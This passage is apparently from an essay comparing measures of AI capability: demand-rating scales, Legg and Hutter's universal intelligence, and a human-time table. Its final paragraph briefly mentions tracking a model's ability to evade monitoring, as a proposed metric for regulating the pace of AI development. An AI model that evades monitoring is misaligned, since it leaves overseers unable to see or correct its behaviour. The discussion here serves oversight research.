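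*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular subjects. A language model uses written guidelines to rate each question on every scale, generally from 0 to 5. Researchers can then describe a system by the level at which it begins to fail on each scale.

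This preserves much of the profile that is lost in a single number. Suppose a system can handle reasoning up to level 3 and knowledge up to level 5. It will probably fail a logic puzzle that demands level 4 reasoning and almost no knowledge, but it may pass a difficult history exam. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on 63 tasks and found that the ratings predicted success on individual questions, including questions from benchmarks they had not used to fit the predictions. The Allen Institute for AI's *BenchMIRT* (2026) is a related method that examines benchmarks question by question to find out which abilities they measure.

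The ratings describe the questions, so in principle they apply to any system that can attempt those questions. But a demand that matters to a language model may not matter to another architecture. Adding information to a question might not make it harder for a system with perfect memory, and that system might have trouble with something that none of the 18 scales describes. If so, its results would not follow the ratings, and researchers would have to add a scale. The method also still refers to people, because the guidelines describe demands in human terms and one of the 18 scales, called volume, rates how long a competent person would need for the task.

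### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out to define intelligence for any machine whatsoever in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. Its universal intelligence is its success across every environment that a computer program could produce:

universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

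Here V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, which Legg and Hutter limit to between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program 1/1,024. The total is higher for more general agents, because an agent that excels in one environment and fails in all the others gets only that environment's weight.

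The definition covers a language model, KataGo, P and a person, since all of them can receive observations and act. It is hard to imagine an architecture it would exclude. It also avoids the problem of choosing tasks, which every benchmark has, because it includes all tasks.

Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, though, and faster computers won't help. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of these run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will eventually stop. There are also infinitely many environments to test. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness approximated the measure by generating random short programs, using them as environments and averaging the agents' rewards. This gave usable scores for simple learning programs, but it tests only a sample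 of the environments in the full definition.

The result also depends on the reference machine, the programming language in which we measure K. Suppose one game takes 5 bits in one language and another game takes 8. An agent that masters only the first game scores 1/32, eight times as much as an agent that masters only the second. In a language where the lengths are swapped, the second agent scores eight times as much as the first.

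Theorists often ignore the choice of language because a fixed-length translator can convert programs from one language to another, so the choice changes K by at most the translator's length. This difference is small when K is in the millions. But K is an exponent in this formula, so a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Jan Leike and Hutter himself examined the consequences in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) and concluded that universal intelligence is entirely subjective. Chollet had the same difficulty finding neutral assumptions on which to base a test of learning.

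### How the alternatives compare with human time

| Scale | Which systems it applies to | How practical it is to measure | What a reading means to a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Any that can attempt the tasks | Practical for tasks of hours, largely estimates for weeks | An amount of human work |
| Pretraining loss | Those that predict text | Cheap for developers, hard for outsiders to check | Little without other models for comparison |
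| ECI | Any that can take several of the benchmarks | Practical, using existing results | A position relative to known models |
| Fewest actions | Any that can use the chosen actions | Practical for well-defined tasks | The number of steps, within one domain |
| Demand ratings | Any that can attempt the questions | Practical, with a language model as rater | A profile of strengths and weaknesses |
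| Universal intelligence | Any agent | Impossible to calculate exactly | Nothing about particular work |

Human time is the easiest of these scales to understand. Only universal intelligence clearly applies to more systems, but this advantage is worth little in practice because nobody can calculate universal intelligence. Demand ratings come closest to replacing human time. They would reveal an unfamiliar profile that a time horizon averages away, but a reader who wants to know whether a system can do a week's work would still need to relate that profile to working time.

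The ECI could serve as a check on human time. If a new architecture did much better or worse on individual benchmarks than its overall capability predicted, evaluators would have reason to doubt its time horizon as well. Unlike a task's human time, however, the ECI's estimated difficulties could change when many systems of the new kind are added, which would also change the scores of old models. Evaluators would therefore have to be careful about refitting the index.

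The greatest risk for a rule on the pace of development is that a company could change architecture so that the rule's scale no longer applies. Pretraining loss is the measure most vulnerable to this, and Kaplan proposes keeping it only as an early warning. He would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last of these doesn't depend on how, or whether, a system predicts text.
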